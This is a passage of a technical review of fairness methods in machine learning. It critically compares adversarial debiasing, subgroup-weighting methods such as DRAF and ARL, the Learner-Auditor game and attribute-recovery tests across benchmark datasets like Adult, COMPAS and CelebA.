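Liu and colleagues may have tested too narrow a range of fairness strengths for the adversarial model. They tried ten values for the discriminator's weight, from 0.5 to 3.5, and fifteen for their own penalty, from 0.000001 to 150. In Zhao and Gordon's experiments, λ = 1 still left a gap of 11 points, and the large reduction appeared only at λ = 5. The two studies may use different scales, but a search that stops at 3.5 could easily miss the useful values. Liu and colleagues report only accuracy and fairness for the adversarial model,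 so it is unclear whether its discriminator ever learned to predict gender.

Liu and colleagues also report inconsistent results for their penalty. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, accuracy on Adult is 84.7% in one table and 24.8% in another. At a width of 10, which they recommend, the second table lists a parity gap of 20.3 points, which is larger than with no penalty. The penalty's advantage over the discriminator therefore depends on settings that the paper does not clearly specify.

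The plain penalty left a parity gap of only 1.29 points, but it more than doubled the equal-opportunity gap. Li and colleagues found that adversarial training also widened the equal-opportunity gap, from 9.6 to 21.8 points. Parity and equal opportunity conflict on this dataset because about 31% of the men and 11% of the women have high incomes. If a model labels 20% of each sex as high earners, it can identify every high-earning woman but at most 65% of the high-earning men.

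### Wins and losses on other datasets

Li and colleagues compared eight conventional methods with eight ways of prompting a language model, which generally did worse. Their results for adversarial training are the most favourable among the recent comparisons. This table gives the parity gap on all six of their tasks, in percentage points, averaged over three random splits:

| Dataset and attribute | No fairness method | Adversarial training | Best of the seven other conventional methods | Accuracy without and with adversarial training |
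|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 18.1 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 84.9%, 84.1% |
| Adult, race | 9.8 | 2.1 | 4.1 | 84.9%, 84.8% |
| COMPAS, sex | 28.4 | 34.8 | 4.0 | 64.6%, 65.0% |
| COMPAS, race | 28.7 | 13.7 | 2.4 | 64.6%, 65.3% |
| Credit, sex | 2.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 81.3%, 81.9% |
| Credit, age | 5.3 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 81.3%, 81.8% |

Adversarial training had the smallest gap on three of the six tasks. On Adult with race, it removed almost four-fifths of the gap while lowering accuracy by a tenth of a point. On Adult with sex, the only method with a smaller gap changes predictions for people near the cut-off after training, and its accuracy was just 77.6%. On COMPAS, the method with the smallest gap also adjusts predictions after training, and it lowered accuracy by about four points.

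Some of these improvements are less impressive than they look. In the credit data, the gap between the sexes was small to begin with. If the test set of about 6,000 people were half men and half women, a perfectly fair model that approved 90% of customers would show an average gap of about 0.6 points by chance. A lead of 0.1 points over three splits is therefore meaningless. The gains in accuracy may not come from the discriminator. The figures without a fairness method are averages over four kinds of model (logistic regression, random forests, support vector machines and neural networks), and a different network could explain a half-point gain.

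Adversarial training's poor result on COMPAS is harder to dismiss. It increased the parity gap between men and women by more than six points and worsened both of the study's error-rate measures, while most of the other methods at least halved the gap. Only about 240 people in each test set were women, so the gap measured on a single split can easily be off by three or four points, but this was true for all the methods.

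In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) examined who gains and who loses from fairness methods. They ran each method 20 times on each of 32 tasks, which combined eight pairs of dataset and attribute with four kinds of model. Adversarial training significantly raised the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable predictions in 16 tasks, had no significant effect in 12, and lowered it in 4. None of the seven other methods lowered it in more than 2 tasks.

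Averaged over the tasks, adversarial training reduced the advantaged group's rate from 48.9% to 46.2% and raised the disadvantaged group's from 34.8% to 35.4%. This narrowed the difference from 14.1 to 10.8 points, mostly by lowering the advantaged group's rate. Reweighting, which gives some training records more influence than others, narrowed it to 6.1 points. Adversarial training did better on true positive rates, shrinking the difference between the averages from 9.9 points to 0.5. Gaps in opposite directions on different tasks can cancel out in such averages.

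The study by Chen and colleagues has more runs than any of the others, but its 32 tasks come from only five datasets. It shares several researchers and the Adult and COMPAS datasets with the 2026 comparison, so the two studies are not independent confirmations of each other.

### Raising the fairness strength

In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that sweeping λ did not reveal the expected range of compromises between accuracy and fairness in knowledge tracing, the task of predicting whether a student will answer the next question correctly. They tested four neural architectures: DKT, a recurrent network; DKVMN, which adds an external memory; and SAKT and AKT, which use attention. They attached a discriminator to the hidden layer of each by gradient reversal.

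Their main measure of unfairness, ABROCA, compares how well a model ranks people within each group. For each group, one plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible cut-off, and ABROCA is the area between the two curves. It is zero if the curves coincide. The sweep used 19,822 students at the Open University, with gender as the sensitive attribute. Each cell gives the AUC, followed by ABROCA in brackets:

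| Architecture | No discriminator | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKT | 0.840 (0.018) | 0.839 (0.018) | 0.839 (0.020) | 0.838 (0.018) |
| DKVMN | 0.841 (0.018) | 0.840 (0.018) | 0.840 (0.018) | 0.839 (0.018) |
| SAKT | 0.839 (0.015) | 0.838 (0.014) | 0.838 (0.015) | 0.837 (0.017) |
| AKT | 0.839 (0.019) | 0.838 (0.018) | 0.839 (0.017) | 0.711 (0.004) |

With AKT, almost nothing changes up to λ = 0.3, but at λ = 1 the model loses 13 points of AUC. The apparent gain in fairness was not statistically significant (p = 0.20), because a model that predicts badly has noisy curves. Dang and colleagues conclude that no usable setting exists, but they tried no value between 0.3 and 1 and trained only one network per setting. A compromise may exist in that interval, or the drop in AUC may come from one unlucky run.

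Fairness probably did not require this collapse. Men answered correctly 71.8% of the time and women 69.4%, and with base rates this close, the bound on accuracy implies that parity should require very little loss of accuracy. The three other architectures lost at most 0.2 points of AUC at λ = 1 on the same data. AKT's own AUC fell only from 0.807 to 0.800 at λ = 1 on a much larger dataset of 118,971 pupils who answered mathematics questions online, and ABROCA stayed at 0.023. The sensitive attribute in that dataset was eligibility for free school meals or similar support.

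For DKT, DKVMN and SAKT, the discriminator ended up close to guessing, but unfairness hardly changed. Dang and colleagues checked that the discriminator was capable of learning. At λ = 0.1, its loss for DKT ended at 0.666, below the 0.692 that guessing would give, and its loss for SAKT dipped to 0.562 partway through training. The check is weakest for AKT, the architecture that collapsed, because the loss stayed at the level of guessing even at λ = 0.1. At λ = 1, the loss finished within 0.005 nats of guessing in every run. Even 0.005 nats of leaked information can allow a parity gap of ten points between groups of equal size, so the hidden layers may hold more information about the sensitive attribute than the loss suggests.

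But removing all information about gender from a representation need not lower ABROCA. Suppose half of the men and half of the women get a score of 0.3, and the rest get 0.7. Men with 0.7 always answer correctly and men with 0.3 never do, while women answer correctly half the time at either score. A discriminator can only guess gender from the score, yet the AUC is 1 for men and 0.5 for women. Training for independence does not address this kind of unfairness. Reweighting did not reduce ABROCA either, and Dang and colleagues suspect that noisy labels and uneven coverage of the groups are the cause. Their table of mitigation results omits the parity gap, the quantity that adversarial training should have reduced.

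### Why a method did badly

Adversarial training can do badly on a benchmark because gradient descent-ascent missed a good solution, because the researchers chose poor settings or used a weak implementation, or because fairness and accuracy really conflict on the data. The knowledge-tracing results suggest a fourth possible reason, that the benchmark measures something the discriminator was never trained to remove.

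If fairness and accuracy really conflict on a dataset, every method should lose accuracy as it reduces the parity gap. Liu and colleagues found this pattern on CelebA, where the task was to predict the label "attractive" from photographs of celebrities. A network without a fairness term had a parity gap of 52 points between the sexes. Five different penalties reduced the gap to between 0.5 and 4 points, but each lowered accuracy by 13 to 16 points. On Adult, the same penalties lowered accuracy by only 2 to 4 points and left gaps below 3 points. A conflict between fairness and accuracy cannot explain the discriminator's result on Adult, because other models were both fairer and more accurate. The most informative design compares methods at the same parity gap and also calculates the lower bound on error from the base rates.

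One way to detect an optimisation failure is to change only the seed between runs, keeping the data split and all other settings fixed. If only some runs end up fair and accurate, a good solution exists and training sometimes fails to find it. Liu and colleagues also varied the split, so their spread of 7.5 points reflects both the split and the seed, though the stable results of the plain penalty suggest that the split mattered less. Recording the discriminator's loss throughout training can also help. A loss that keeps rising and falling suggests that the encoder and discriminator are circling without converging, while one that stays near zero suggests that the encoder has stopped receiving useful gradients. A loss that never drops below the level of guessing is ambiguous, because the encoder may have succeeded or the discriminator may be broken. Dang and colleagues' test with a weak λ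 was meant to distinguish these two cases.

Giving every method the same search budget, as Edwards and Storkey did, makes it easier to rule out poor tuning as the reason a method does badly. The prototype method in their comparison was sensitive to its settings and often got stuck in training, so trying only a few settings could have made it look much worse than it is. Poor tuning could still explain Liu and colleagues' adversarial result, because their tuning ranges were unequal, and the results of the knowledge-tracing sweep, because it ran each setting only once.

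Implementations differ even before anyone adds a fairness method. On COMPAS, the untreated parity gap between men and women was 13.2 points in Liu and colleagues' study and 28.4 in Li and colleagues'. The studies may have prepared the data differently or defined the gap differently, since it can be computed from yes-or-no decisions or from average probabilities. This 15.2-point difference is larger than most of the differences between methods. *FFB* (2023), a benchmark of methods that build fairness into training, provides standardised data preparation and open-source reference implementations to reduce such discrepancies. With shared code, a surprising result is more likely to reflect the method than the way one team loaded the data. But a mistake in shared code can affect every study that uses it, so reproducing a published success with the same code remains a useful check.

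### Small datasets, few runs and arbitrary stopping points

The usual datasets are old and small. Adult comes from the 1994 US census, COMPAS has about 6,000 people, and the German credit data have 1,000. Chen and colleagues test on 30% of the records, which leaves 300 people from the German data. If 200 of them are in one group and 100 in the other, and the model approves about three-quarters of each, the measured gap in approval rates has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. One test set of this size cannot reliably distinguish a 10-point gap from no gap.

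Using more seeds with the same test set does not remove this error, but it shows how much the results depend on the training run. Without a discriminator, ABROCA for gender on the Open University data varied by up to 0.0034 across three seeds. Dang and colleagues' fairness methods changed it by only 0.0015 at most, apart from the collapsed run. On the larger dataset of pupils, retraining changed the value by at most 0.0006. Li and colleagues used only three splits.

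The definition of the label can also determine the result. In the Open University data, Dang and colleagues counted an assessment as correct if it scored at least 70. At a threshold of 60, the gender difference was not significant for any architecture, and at 40, the official pass mark, it was about twice as large as at 70. Accuracy also depends on the labels, so if the recorded labels are biased, a model that corrects the bias may score lower. *FFB* reports average precision and AUC as well as accuracy to reduce this problem, but both are calculated from the same labels.

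Measured fairness also depends on the mix of people in the test set. Li and colleagues evaluated their language-model methods on Adult using both samples with equal numbers from each group and income class and samples with the natural proportions. The parity gap was more than twice as large on the natural samples, so a benchmark with a balanced test set can make a method look much fairer than it would be in use.

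The gaps reported above are for one attribute at a time, so they could miss unfairness to combined groups such as older women. Chen and colleagues also tested combinations of attributes. Liu and colleagues did too, but without the discriminator.

Results can also depend on when training stops. Liu and colleagues train for 150 passes through the data. Dang and colleagues stop according to the AUC on validation data, which ignores fairness and may favour a model whose encoder leaks the sensitive attribute. Edwards and Storkey choose among finished models by accuracy minus a multiple of the parity gap. In ordinary training, these rules often lead to similar models because the loss settles down. When an encoder and a discriminator keep changing in response to each other, stopping a few passes earlier or later can turn a fair encoder into an unfair one, and a table that lists only the final model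 does not show this.

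## What experiments with subgroup weights found

Experiments that train for fairness to many combined groups at once are rarer than single-attribute benchmarks. For DRAF, which trains one discriminator together with a subgroup weight vector v, nearly all the evidence comes from the team that developed it. Kim and colleagues tested it on four datasets:

| Dataset | Records | What the model predicts | Sensitive attributes | Occupied subgroups | Subgroups with at most 1% of the records |
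|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | High income | 4 | 16 | 2 |
| Dutch | 60,420 | Level of occupation | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| CivilComments | 3,365 | Whether an online comment is toxic | 3 | 24 | 3 |
| Communities | 1,994 | Whether a US community has a high rate of violent crime | 18 | 1,180 | 1,175 |

Each record in the Communities dataset describes a place, not a person. The 18 attributes cover the place's racial make-up, the incomes of its racial groups, immigration, and language. The average non-empty subgroup contains fewer than two communities.

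### How the comparison worked

Kim and colleagues split each dataset at random five times and averaged the results. They used 60% of the records for training, 20% for choosing settings and 20% for testing. For the Communities dataset, the shares were 50%, 10% and 40%, which left more records per subgroup in the test set. The predictor was a small neural network.

Kim and colleagues compared DRAF with three other methods. The first measures the gap in average score for each attribute separately and penalises the sum of the gaps. The second, GerryFair, is based on Kearns and colleagues' game and penalises the largest size-weighted violation in any full subgroup, such as married white women over 40. The third adjusts a finished model's scores until the groups' distributions match. Kim and colleagues re-implemented the second and third methods. They re-implemented GerryFair because the released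 code handles only error rates, not demographic parity. Their version replaces the game between Learner and Auditor with gradient descent on a penalty. It covers only full subgroups, whereas the original framework also allows broad groups such as all women.

To trace the trade-off between accuracy and fairness, they ran DRAF with 17 values of λ from 0 to 20. They also tried seven values of γ, the minimum share of records a full subgroup needs to be on DRAF's list. For each dataset, they kept the γ with the best trade-off curve on the validation data. In the preprint, this was 0.01 for Adult and Communities, 0.001 for CivilComments and 0.3 for Dutch. DRAF therefore had up to 119 combinations of settings, compared with 17 for the per-attribute penalty and 10 for GerryFair. They chose γ for Communities using only about 200 validation records. Within each run, they kept the training round with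 the highest validation accuracy, regardless of fairness.

### Where DRAF helped

On Adult and Dutch, DRAF, GerryFair and the per-attribute penalty had almost the same trade-off curves. The penalty was slightly better on Adult's test data. Kim and colleagues attribute this to differences between the training and test records, since the three methods were about equal in training. A simple penalty without a discriminator was therefore enough when there were few attributes and many people. On CivilComments, the penalty was worse than the other two methods on subgroup fairness, and GerryFair was slightly worse than DRAF on single attributes when the fairness requirement was strict.

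On Communities, DRAF beat the per-attribute penalty on both single attributes and subgroups, and it beat GerryFair on single attributes. GerryFair's loss is unsurprising because this version was not set up to protect single-attribute groups. It is more surprising that the penalty lost on single attributes, since it targets those groups directly. One possible reason is that the penalty sums 18 gaps in average score, while the test measured the single worst gap in yes-or-no predictions.

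These results are weak evidence about the 1,175 smallest subgroups. The test weights each subgroup's gap by the subgroup's size, so a subgroup with 1% of the records can have a weighted gap of at most 0.01. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) notes that Kearns and colleagues' definition relaxes the condition for small groups in this way. With γ at 0.01, DRAF's list also included only five of the full subgroups in Communities. Its advantage there was mainly that it protected broad groups while still controlling the gaps for the few large subgroups.

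In a more controlled test, Kim and colleagues kept the Adult dataset and changed only the subgroup sizes. They cut the five smallest subgroups, which had between 192 and 964 people, to between 46 and 60 people each. DRAF now did better than the other methods at strict levels of fairness, which supports the idea that small subgroups give it an advantage.

Their test with missing data is harder to interpret. They deleted marital status for 1% of the people in Adult, and DRAF then had a better trade-off than GerryFair. According to the main text, GerryFair had to discard the people with missing values, but according to the appendix, it discarded the whole column. Losing 1% of the people should hardly matter in a dataset this large, whereas without the column GerryFair could not check marital status at all.

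### Equalized odds and running time

For equalized odds, the comparison was with FairICP, another adversarial method that handles several attributes. Kim and colleagues report these results on Adult, where lower values are fairer:

| | No fairness term | FairICP | DRAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.855 | 0.804 | 0.804 |
| True positive rates, worst single attribute | 0.0993 | 0.0342 | 0.0155 |
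| False positive rates, worst single attribute | 0.0886 | 0.0150 | 0.0010 |
| True positive rates, worst subgroup | 0.0565 | 0.0154 | 0.0056 |
| False positive rates, worst subgroup | 0.0284 | 0.0043 | 0.0004 |

DRAF's values are less than half FairICP's at the same accuracy. The values are weighted by group size, so for a binary attribute the actual difference between the groups is at least twice the reported value.

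Both methods gave up a lot of accuracy for this. About 76% of the people in Adult have low incomes, so always predicting "low" would be 76% accurate, and both methods lost more than half of the original network's lead over that baseline. A model can also easily achieve small gaps by labelling very few people as high earners. If it found 25% of the high earners and mislabelled 2% of everyone else, it would be about 80% accurate, and with false positive rates that low, the gaps in those rates between groups would probably be tiny. The table can't rule this out because it lists the gaps but not the rates themselves. The possibility matters because DRAF's printed penalty for equalized odds compares the wrong groups and penalizes even a perfect predictor.

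DRAF also works with more than two classes. On the Communities dataset, with five levels of crime as the classes and one sensitive attribute, it reached 38.0% accuracy with a gap of 0.054. A method designed for several classes reached 36.5% with a gap of 0.056, and a model without a fairness term reached 45.7% with a gap of 0.108.

DRAF's running time grew slowly with the number of subgroups. On 65,536 artificial records with randomly assigned attributes, going from 16 to 4,096 possible subgroups increased it by 5%, and going to 16,384 increased it by 27%. The test timed only DRAF, so it does not show whether DRAF is faster than a simple penalty.

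### Where the weights ended up

In theory, the surrogate that DRAF penalises can be much larger than the worst gap on the list. Kim and colleagues checked this on CivilComments by measuring the distance from v to the nearest coordinate vector, where the surrogate equals the gap for a single subset. The distances shrank during training, and most were close to zero after 200 passes through the data.

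The surrogate was therefore nearly tight in these runs, though it need not be exact. If v has weight 0.995 on one subset and 0.1 on its complement, it is only 0.1 away from a coordinate vector, and the surrogate is about 12% above the gap.

However, when the list includes complementary groups, such as Christians and everyone else, a coordinate vector for one of them never gives the largest value, so runs that end near such a vector have not found the maximum that the upper bound on the worst gap requires. In practice DRAF seems to penalise one subset at a time, and its protection depends on whether v ends near the vector for the right subset. Across trained models on all four datasets, the surrogate rose and fell with the largest distance between a listed subset and everyone else, which suggests that v usually did. The paper reports the distances to coordinate vectors only for CivilComments.

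### Signs of instability

DRAF's default discriminator is a sigmoid of a weighted sum. When Kim and colleagues replaced it with a deep neural network, the results got worse in most cases, which they attribute to less stable training. Replacing the sigmoid with ReLU worked about as well as the default, except on Adult, and slightly better on Communities. The test may favour the sigmoid because DRAF's predictor outputs a single number and the main fairness scores count how many people are above 0.5. A steep sigmoid detects differences in that count, while a deep discriminator can also detect differences that these scores ignore.

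The list of subsets affects stability too. Kim and colleagues trained a variant without the single-attribute groups. On Communities, its gap for single attributes dropped sharply at λ = 0.2, and no setting between 0.2 and 0.3 gave an intermediate level of fairness. On other datasets, the variant could be fair to subgroups but unfair to single-attribute groups.

DRAF did not reliably reduce the gap in test predictions for small subgroups. Kim and colleagues compared each subgroup's gap with and without DRAF, and sorted the results by subgroup size. The gap shrank for large subgroups at every γ they tried. It also shrank for medium-sized subgroups when γ was low, but at γ = 0.4 most of them saw no change or got worse. For small subgroups, the improvement varied widely around zero or below at every γ, as one would expect from their theorem on sample size.

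### The game between a Learner and an Auditor

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, tested the original game on Communities, law students, secondary-school students and a reduced version of Adult with 2,021 people. They aimed to equalize false positive rates across all groups that a linear rule on the sensitive attributes can define. In each round, the Learner trains a classifier against the groups found so far, and the Auditor finds the group that the average of all past classifiers treats worst. Both players used linear regression as a shortcut, so the theoretical guarantees did not strictly apply.

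The algorithm converged within thousands of rounds on the law student data and behaved similarly on Communities. On Adult, the error was still oscillating after about 180,000 rounds. Even so, the rounds produced many tradeoffs between error and fairness, and Kearns and colleagues suggest using the algorithm as a search tool when it fails to converge.

The Auditor relies on a shortcut and could miss violations, so Kearns and colleagues exhaustively checked 400 groups on the Communities dataset, defined by the shares of white and Black residents. At the start, 61% of these groups had a size-weighted violation above 0.02. For a group with 10% of the population, 0.02 corresponds to a difference of 20 percentage points in false positive rates. The bias had reversed direction by round 7 and reversed again by round 13. The swings then became smaller, and after 1,301 rounds no group's violation exceeded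 0.0028. The Auditor had therefore not missed a large violation, at least with only two attributes.

The loss of accuracy varied by dataset. On Communities, reducing the worst violation from 0.026 to below 0.005 raised the error from 12% to 16%. On the secondary-school student data, the game eliminated the measured violation and raised the error by 2 points. On the same data, an algorithm that protected only single attributes could not reduce the violation below 0.002 and raised the error by more than 3 points.

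Fairness to single attributes did not usually extend to subgroups. The single-attribute algorithm left much larger violations than the game did on three of the four datasets, but did almost as well on the fourth, which covered law students. Kim and colleagues, however, found that their per-attribute penalty matched both subgroup methods on Adult. They compared approval rates in 16 fixed subgroups, whereas Kearns and colleagues compared false positive rates and let the Auditor search a much larger class of groups.

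All of Kearns and colleagues' figures come from the training data. They did this to study the algorithm's behaviour separately from how well it generalises. But the student dataset has only 396 records, so a classifier with no violation in training could easily have one on new students.

### Weights learned without group labels

Lahoti and colleagues tested ARL, their method of learning weights without seeing the sensitive attributes, on Adult, on law-school records (LSAC) where the task is to predict who passes the bar exam, and on COMPAS. They then computed the AUC separately for groups defined by race and sex. The table gives averages over ten runs, first with equal weights and then with learned ones:

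| Dataset | Overall AUC | Lowest AUC of any group | AUC of the smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.898, 0.907 | 0.867, 0.881 | 0.875, 0.942 |
| LSAC | 0.813, 0.823 | 0.790, 0.798 | 0.824, 0.832 |
| COMPAS | 0.748, 0.743 | 0.674, 0.658 | 0.774, 0.785 |

The largest gain from learned weights went to Black women in the Adult dataset, but the weights did not make the groups more equal. Men and women in Adult both had an AUC of 0.882 with equal weights. Learned weights raised this to 0.930 for women and 0.885 for men, which improved predictions for nearly everyone but opened a gap of 4.5 points between the sexes. White men were now the lowest group, although their AUC rose from 0.879 to 0.881.

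Much of the gain on Adult probably came from correcting an imbalance in the labels. Only 23% of the people have high incomes, and ARL gave them high weights even when the model already classified them correctly. Fixed weights that were larger for rarer combinations of group and label raised the AUC for Black women to 0.932, while fixed weights based on group alone raised it to only 0.883.

Lahoti and colleagues also tested whether ARL would do better with access to the sensitive attributes. Adding race and sex to the weighting network's inputs made no difference to the lowest AUC on Adult and raised it from 0.798 to 0.808 on LSAC. On COMPAS, the lowest AUC was 0.681 with a weighting network given only the sensitive attributes and the label, compared with 0.658 for ARL. They suspect that ARL gained nothing on COMPAS because the labels are noisy and because race is hard to infer from the other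 columns. A linear model predicted race correctly for 61% of people in COMPAS, compared with 90% in Adult. But white people outnumber Black people by about nine to one in Adult, so guessing "white" every time would also be right about 90% of the time. About 60% of the Black and white defendants in COMPAS are Black, so guessing "Black" every time would do about as well as the model there too. These figures therefore cannot explain why ARL helped on one dataset and not on the other.

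A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Lahoti and colleagues noted that the main competing method, an earlier one that concentrates on the people with the largest errors, did worse than plain training. On LSAC and COMPAS this was true however the team tuned it, so beating it there is weak evidence for the new method. Another reviewer asked whether complex weighting networks simply pick out outliers, since a linear one had worked best. DRAF's simple discriminator also did better than a deep one, which suggests that a more powerful maximising player can be a disadvantage on datasets of this size.

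### Replications and newer work

As of December 2026, no independent team appears to have replicated the DRAF experiments or used the method as a baseline. The GitHub user TomFrederik published a separate implementation of ARL, with results, in *Reproducibility Project*, but the project's front page does not state whether the results matched the original ones. *Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information* (2026) reports that its method, which is designed to reduce the differences between all groups instead of improving results for the lowest-performing one, did better than ARL on photographs of faces.

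A related problem appears in clustering, which groups similar people without using labels. *COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering* (2026) notes that an earlier method becomes numerically unstable when some subgroups are very small, and replaces that method's penalty with one based on covariance. It also adds separate control over single attributes, which is consistent with what Kim and colleagues found when they removed the single-attribute groups from DRAF's list.

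Other recent work focuses on measurement. One way to handle tiny subgroups is to combine their data with a prior assumption about their likely rates. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) warns that with many attributes, this assumption can determine the result, and it measures the distance between groups in a way that needs less data. Ferrara notes that confidence intervals from resampling are unreliable for extremely small groups, and combines a Bayesian model with mathematical bounds on the error. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) includes statistical significance in the training penalty.

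Combining several fairness methods may also help. *FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026) evaluated single and combined methods on intersecting subgroups, with medical uses in mind. In synthetic experiments, combinations improved average fairness more than single methods did, but reduced performance modestly. The effects were not additive and depended on the setting, so a method's gain on its own does not predict what it will contribute to a combination.

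## What happens when a new attacker tries to recover the attribute

A recovery test examines the representation itself, whereas most of the benchmarks so far judge a method by the finished model's decisions. The tester freezes the encoder, trains a new attacker on the vectors of people whose sensitive attribute is known, and compares the attacker's accuracy on new people with chance and with the discriminator's final score. If the attacker beats chance and the discriminator did not, the discriminator's score wrongly suggested that the attribute could not be recovered.

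### Tweets that got past the discriminator

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, ran this test on tweets from which they had deleted emojis and user names. One task was to predict whether a tweet had contained positive or negative emojis, and the other was to predict whether it had mentioned another user. Age and gender labels came from the hand-checked profiles of 436 Twitter users. Race labels came from an earlier model that used each user's location and choice of words, so "race" here is partly a label for dialect.

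The encoder was a recurrent network, which reads a tweet word by word. The discriminator and the attacker were identical small networks with one hidden layer of 300 units. Every dataset had equal numbers of tweets from each group and each task class, so guessing was right 50% of the time.

During training, the discriminator's accuracy fell to about 50% and stayed there. The attackers did better:

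| Task and attribute | Attacker's accuracy without adversarial training | Attacker's accuracy after adversarial training | Task accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

Adversarial training removed some information about the sensitive attributes, cutting the attacker's lead over chance by 59% for race in the sentiment task but by only 16% for gender. Even an attacker accuracy of 63.1% allows a parity gap of up to 26 points.

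Elazar and Goldberg then tried to strengthen the discriminator. They gave it up to 8,000 hidden units, varied λ from 0.5 to 5, and trained the encoder against several discriminators with different starting weights. These are the attacker's accuracies for the best setting of each kind:

| | Race (sentiment) | Gender (mentions) | Age (mentions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard discriminator, λ = 1 | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
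| Best larger discriminator | 56.2% | 55.4% | 54.3% |
| Best other λ | 56.8% | 54.9% | 53.2% |
| Five discriminators | 54.8% | 54.1% | 55.7% |

No setting worked best everywhere, and some made things worse. With 5,000 hidden units, the attacker recovered age 60.2% of the time, slightly more often than with no discriminator. At λ = 5 the sentiment classifier did no better than guessing, and with ten discriminators the model could not learn the main task. Combining the remedies did not help. The table also makes the remedies look somewhat better than they are, since it shows the best of several settings on the same development data.

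### Whether the leak extends to new people

The gender and age results soon ran into trouble. With only 436 authors, an attacker may learn the habits of those particular people instead of anything general about men and women. Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, a team that included Elazar, repeated the experiment on mentions and then tested the attackers on text from other people:

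| Test data | Age, without and with adversarial training | Gender, without and with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Other authors from the same collection | 67.9%, 53.5% | 56.8%, 53.7% |
| 100 new Twitter authors | not tested | 50.9%, 52.6% |
| Blogs | 50.6%, 55.1% | 50.9%, 50.0% |
| Hotel reviews | 51.0%, 50.3% | 50.4%, 49.3% |

Outside the original collection, the attackers mostly performed close to chance, even when the encoder had never faced a discriminator. Age in blogs was an exception, where the adversarially trained encoder leaked more than the one trained without a discriminator. Barrett and colleagues also showed 28 volunteers the ten tweets for which the attackers had predicted the writer's gender most confidently, and the volunteers couldn't tell which ones men had written.

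Barrett and colleagues conclude that the leak consisted of correlations peculiar to one sample, which would not bias the model's decisions on new samples. The first claim has good support, but the experiment doesn't establish the second because every attacker was trained on the original tweets. An attacker trained on hotel reviews might find other traces of gender in the vectors for those reviews, and a company with its own customers' data would train that kind of attacker.

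They did not retest race, where the leak was largest. On 166,000 tweets not used to train the encoder, Elazar and Goldberg's attacker identified race 59.7% of the time, up from 56.0% on the original development tweets. So the race result holds for new tweets from the same corpus, though neither study tested it on another corpus.

### Faces, photographs and health records

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, tested seven datasets of faces, scenes, text and health records, using attackers built like the discriminator. After adversarial training, the attacker still clearly beat guessing on six of them. On health records, it identified a patient's age group (one of nine) 32.0% of the time, compared with 32.5% without a discriminator and 16% by guessing. On the seventh dataset, the attacker did little better than guessing, but accuracy on the main task fell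 from 77% to 52%.

Raising the fairness strength did not stop a new attacker from recovering the attribute. On two datasets, it hurt performance on the main task while the attribute leaked about as much as before or slightly less. On two others, the attacker became more accurate.

Song and Shmatikov also strengthened the attack with a step they call de-censoring. The attacker first trains an ordinary network to predict the sensitive attribute from its own labelled data. The attacker then learns to convert the protected vectors into something close to that network's internal vectors, and predicts the attribute from the result. On photographs of places, where the attribute to hide was the exact type of scene, this raised the attacker's accuracy from 12.6% to 19.7%. The conversion can't add information about the photograph, so the protected vectors must have contained information that the direct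 attack missed.

A discriminator can't help with groups that are missing from the training data, because it has no examples of them to learn from. Song and Shmatikov trained gender classifiers, without a discriminator, on faces of a single race, then had an attacker sort new faces into four racial groups using the classifiers' vectors. The attacker was right about 61% of the time, compared with 43% for guessing and 62% when the classifier was trained on all the groups.

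The largest of these tests, by Cerrato and colleagues, replaced the hand-built attacker with automated machine learning, which searches over types of model and their settings. They ran about 110,000 fits on the representations from eight methods and six datasets. The adversarial method, which used gradient reversal, still leaked the sensitive attribute at many or all strengths of the fairness term. However, they chose each method's settings by task performance with that term switched off. Settings chosen to hide the attribute might have reduced the leakage.

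### Recovery tests in 2026

Newer systems show the same pattern. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate a mouse's age from the activity of its genes. They also trained a large discriminator to predict four attributes from the network's representation: sex, tissue, measuring platform and source study. The discriminator received five updates for every two adversarial updates to the encoder.

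The discriminator's predictions became less and less correlated with the true attributes, as intended. But a logistic regression trained afterwards still recovered what Paul and colleagues call a considerable amount of signal. The regression's accuracy generally fell as they raised the fairness strength, though not steadily. Their baseline was the same regression trained on shuffled labels, which shows how well an attacker does without any real signal.

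Tang, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *FairNVT*, hide the attribute with noise instead of a discriminator, but their test is instructive for both approaches. They attach two small trainable modules to a frozen image network. One produces a task vector, and the other produces a sensitive vector that is meant to absorb information about gender or age. FairNVT adds random noise to the sensitive vector, joins the two end to end, and gives the result to the task classifier. These are the attackers' balanced accuracies on CelebA photographs:

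| What the attacker received | Gender (task: smiling) | Age (task: big nose) |
|---|---|---|
| Task vector alone | 68.6% | 60.4% |
| Joined vector, standard attacker | 51.7% | 53.2% |
| Joined vector, 3 hidden layers | 50.8% | 53.3% |
| Joined vector, 10 hidden layers | 51.1% | 53.6% |
| Joined vector, average of 5 noisy copies | 62.0% | 59.7% |
| Joined vector, average of 50 noisy copies | 92.3% | 76.3% |

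Deeper attackers did almost no better on FairNVT's joined vector, but this is weak evidence that the vector hides gender. It contains the task vector unchanged, and another attacker had already reached 68.6% for gender from the task vector alone. All three attackers on the joined vector scored lower than that, probably because the noise in the other half obscured the useful coordinates during training.

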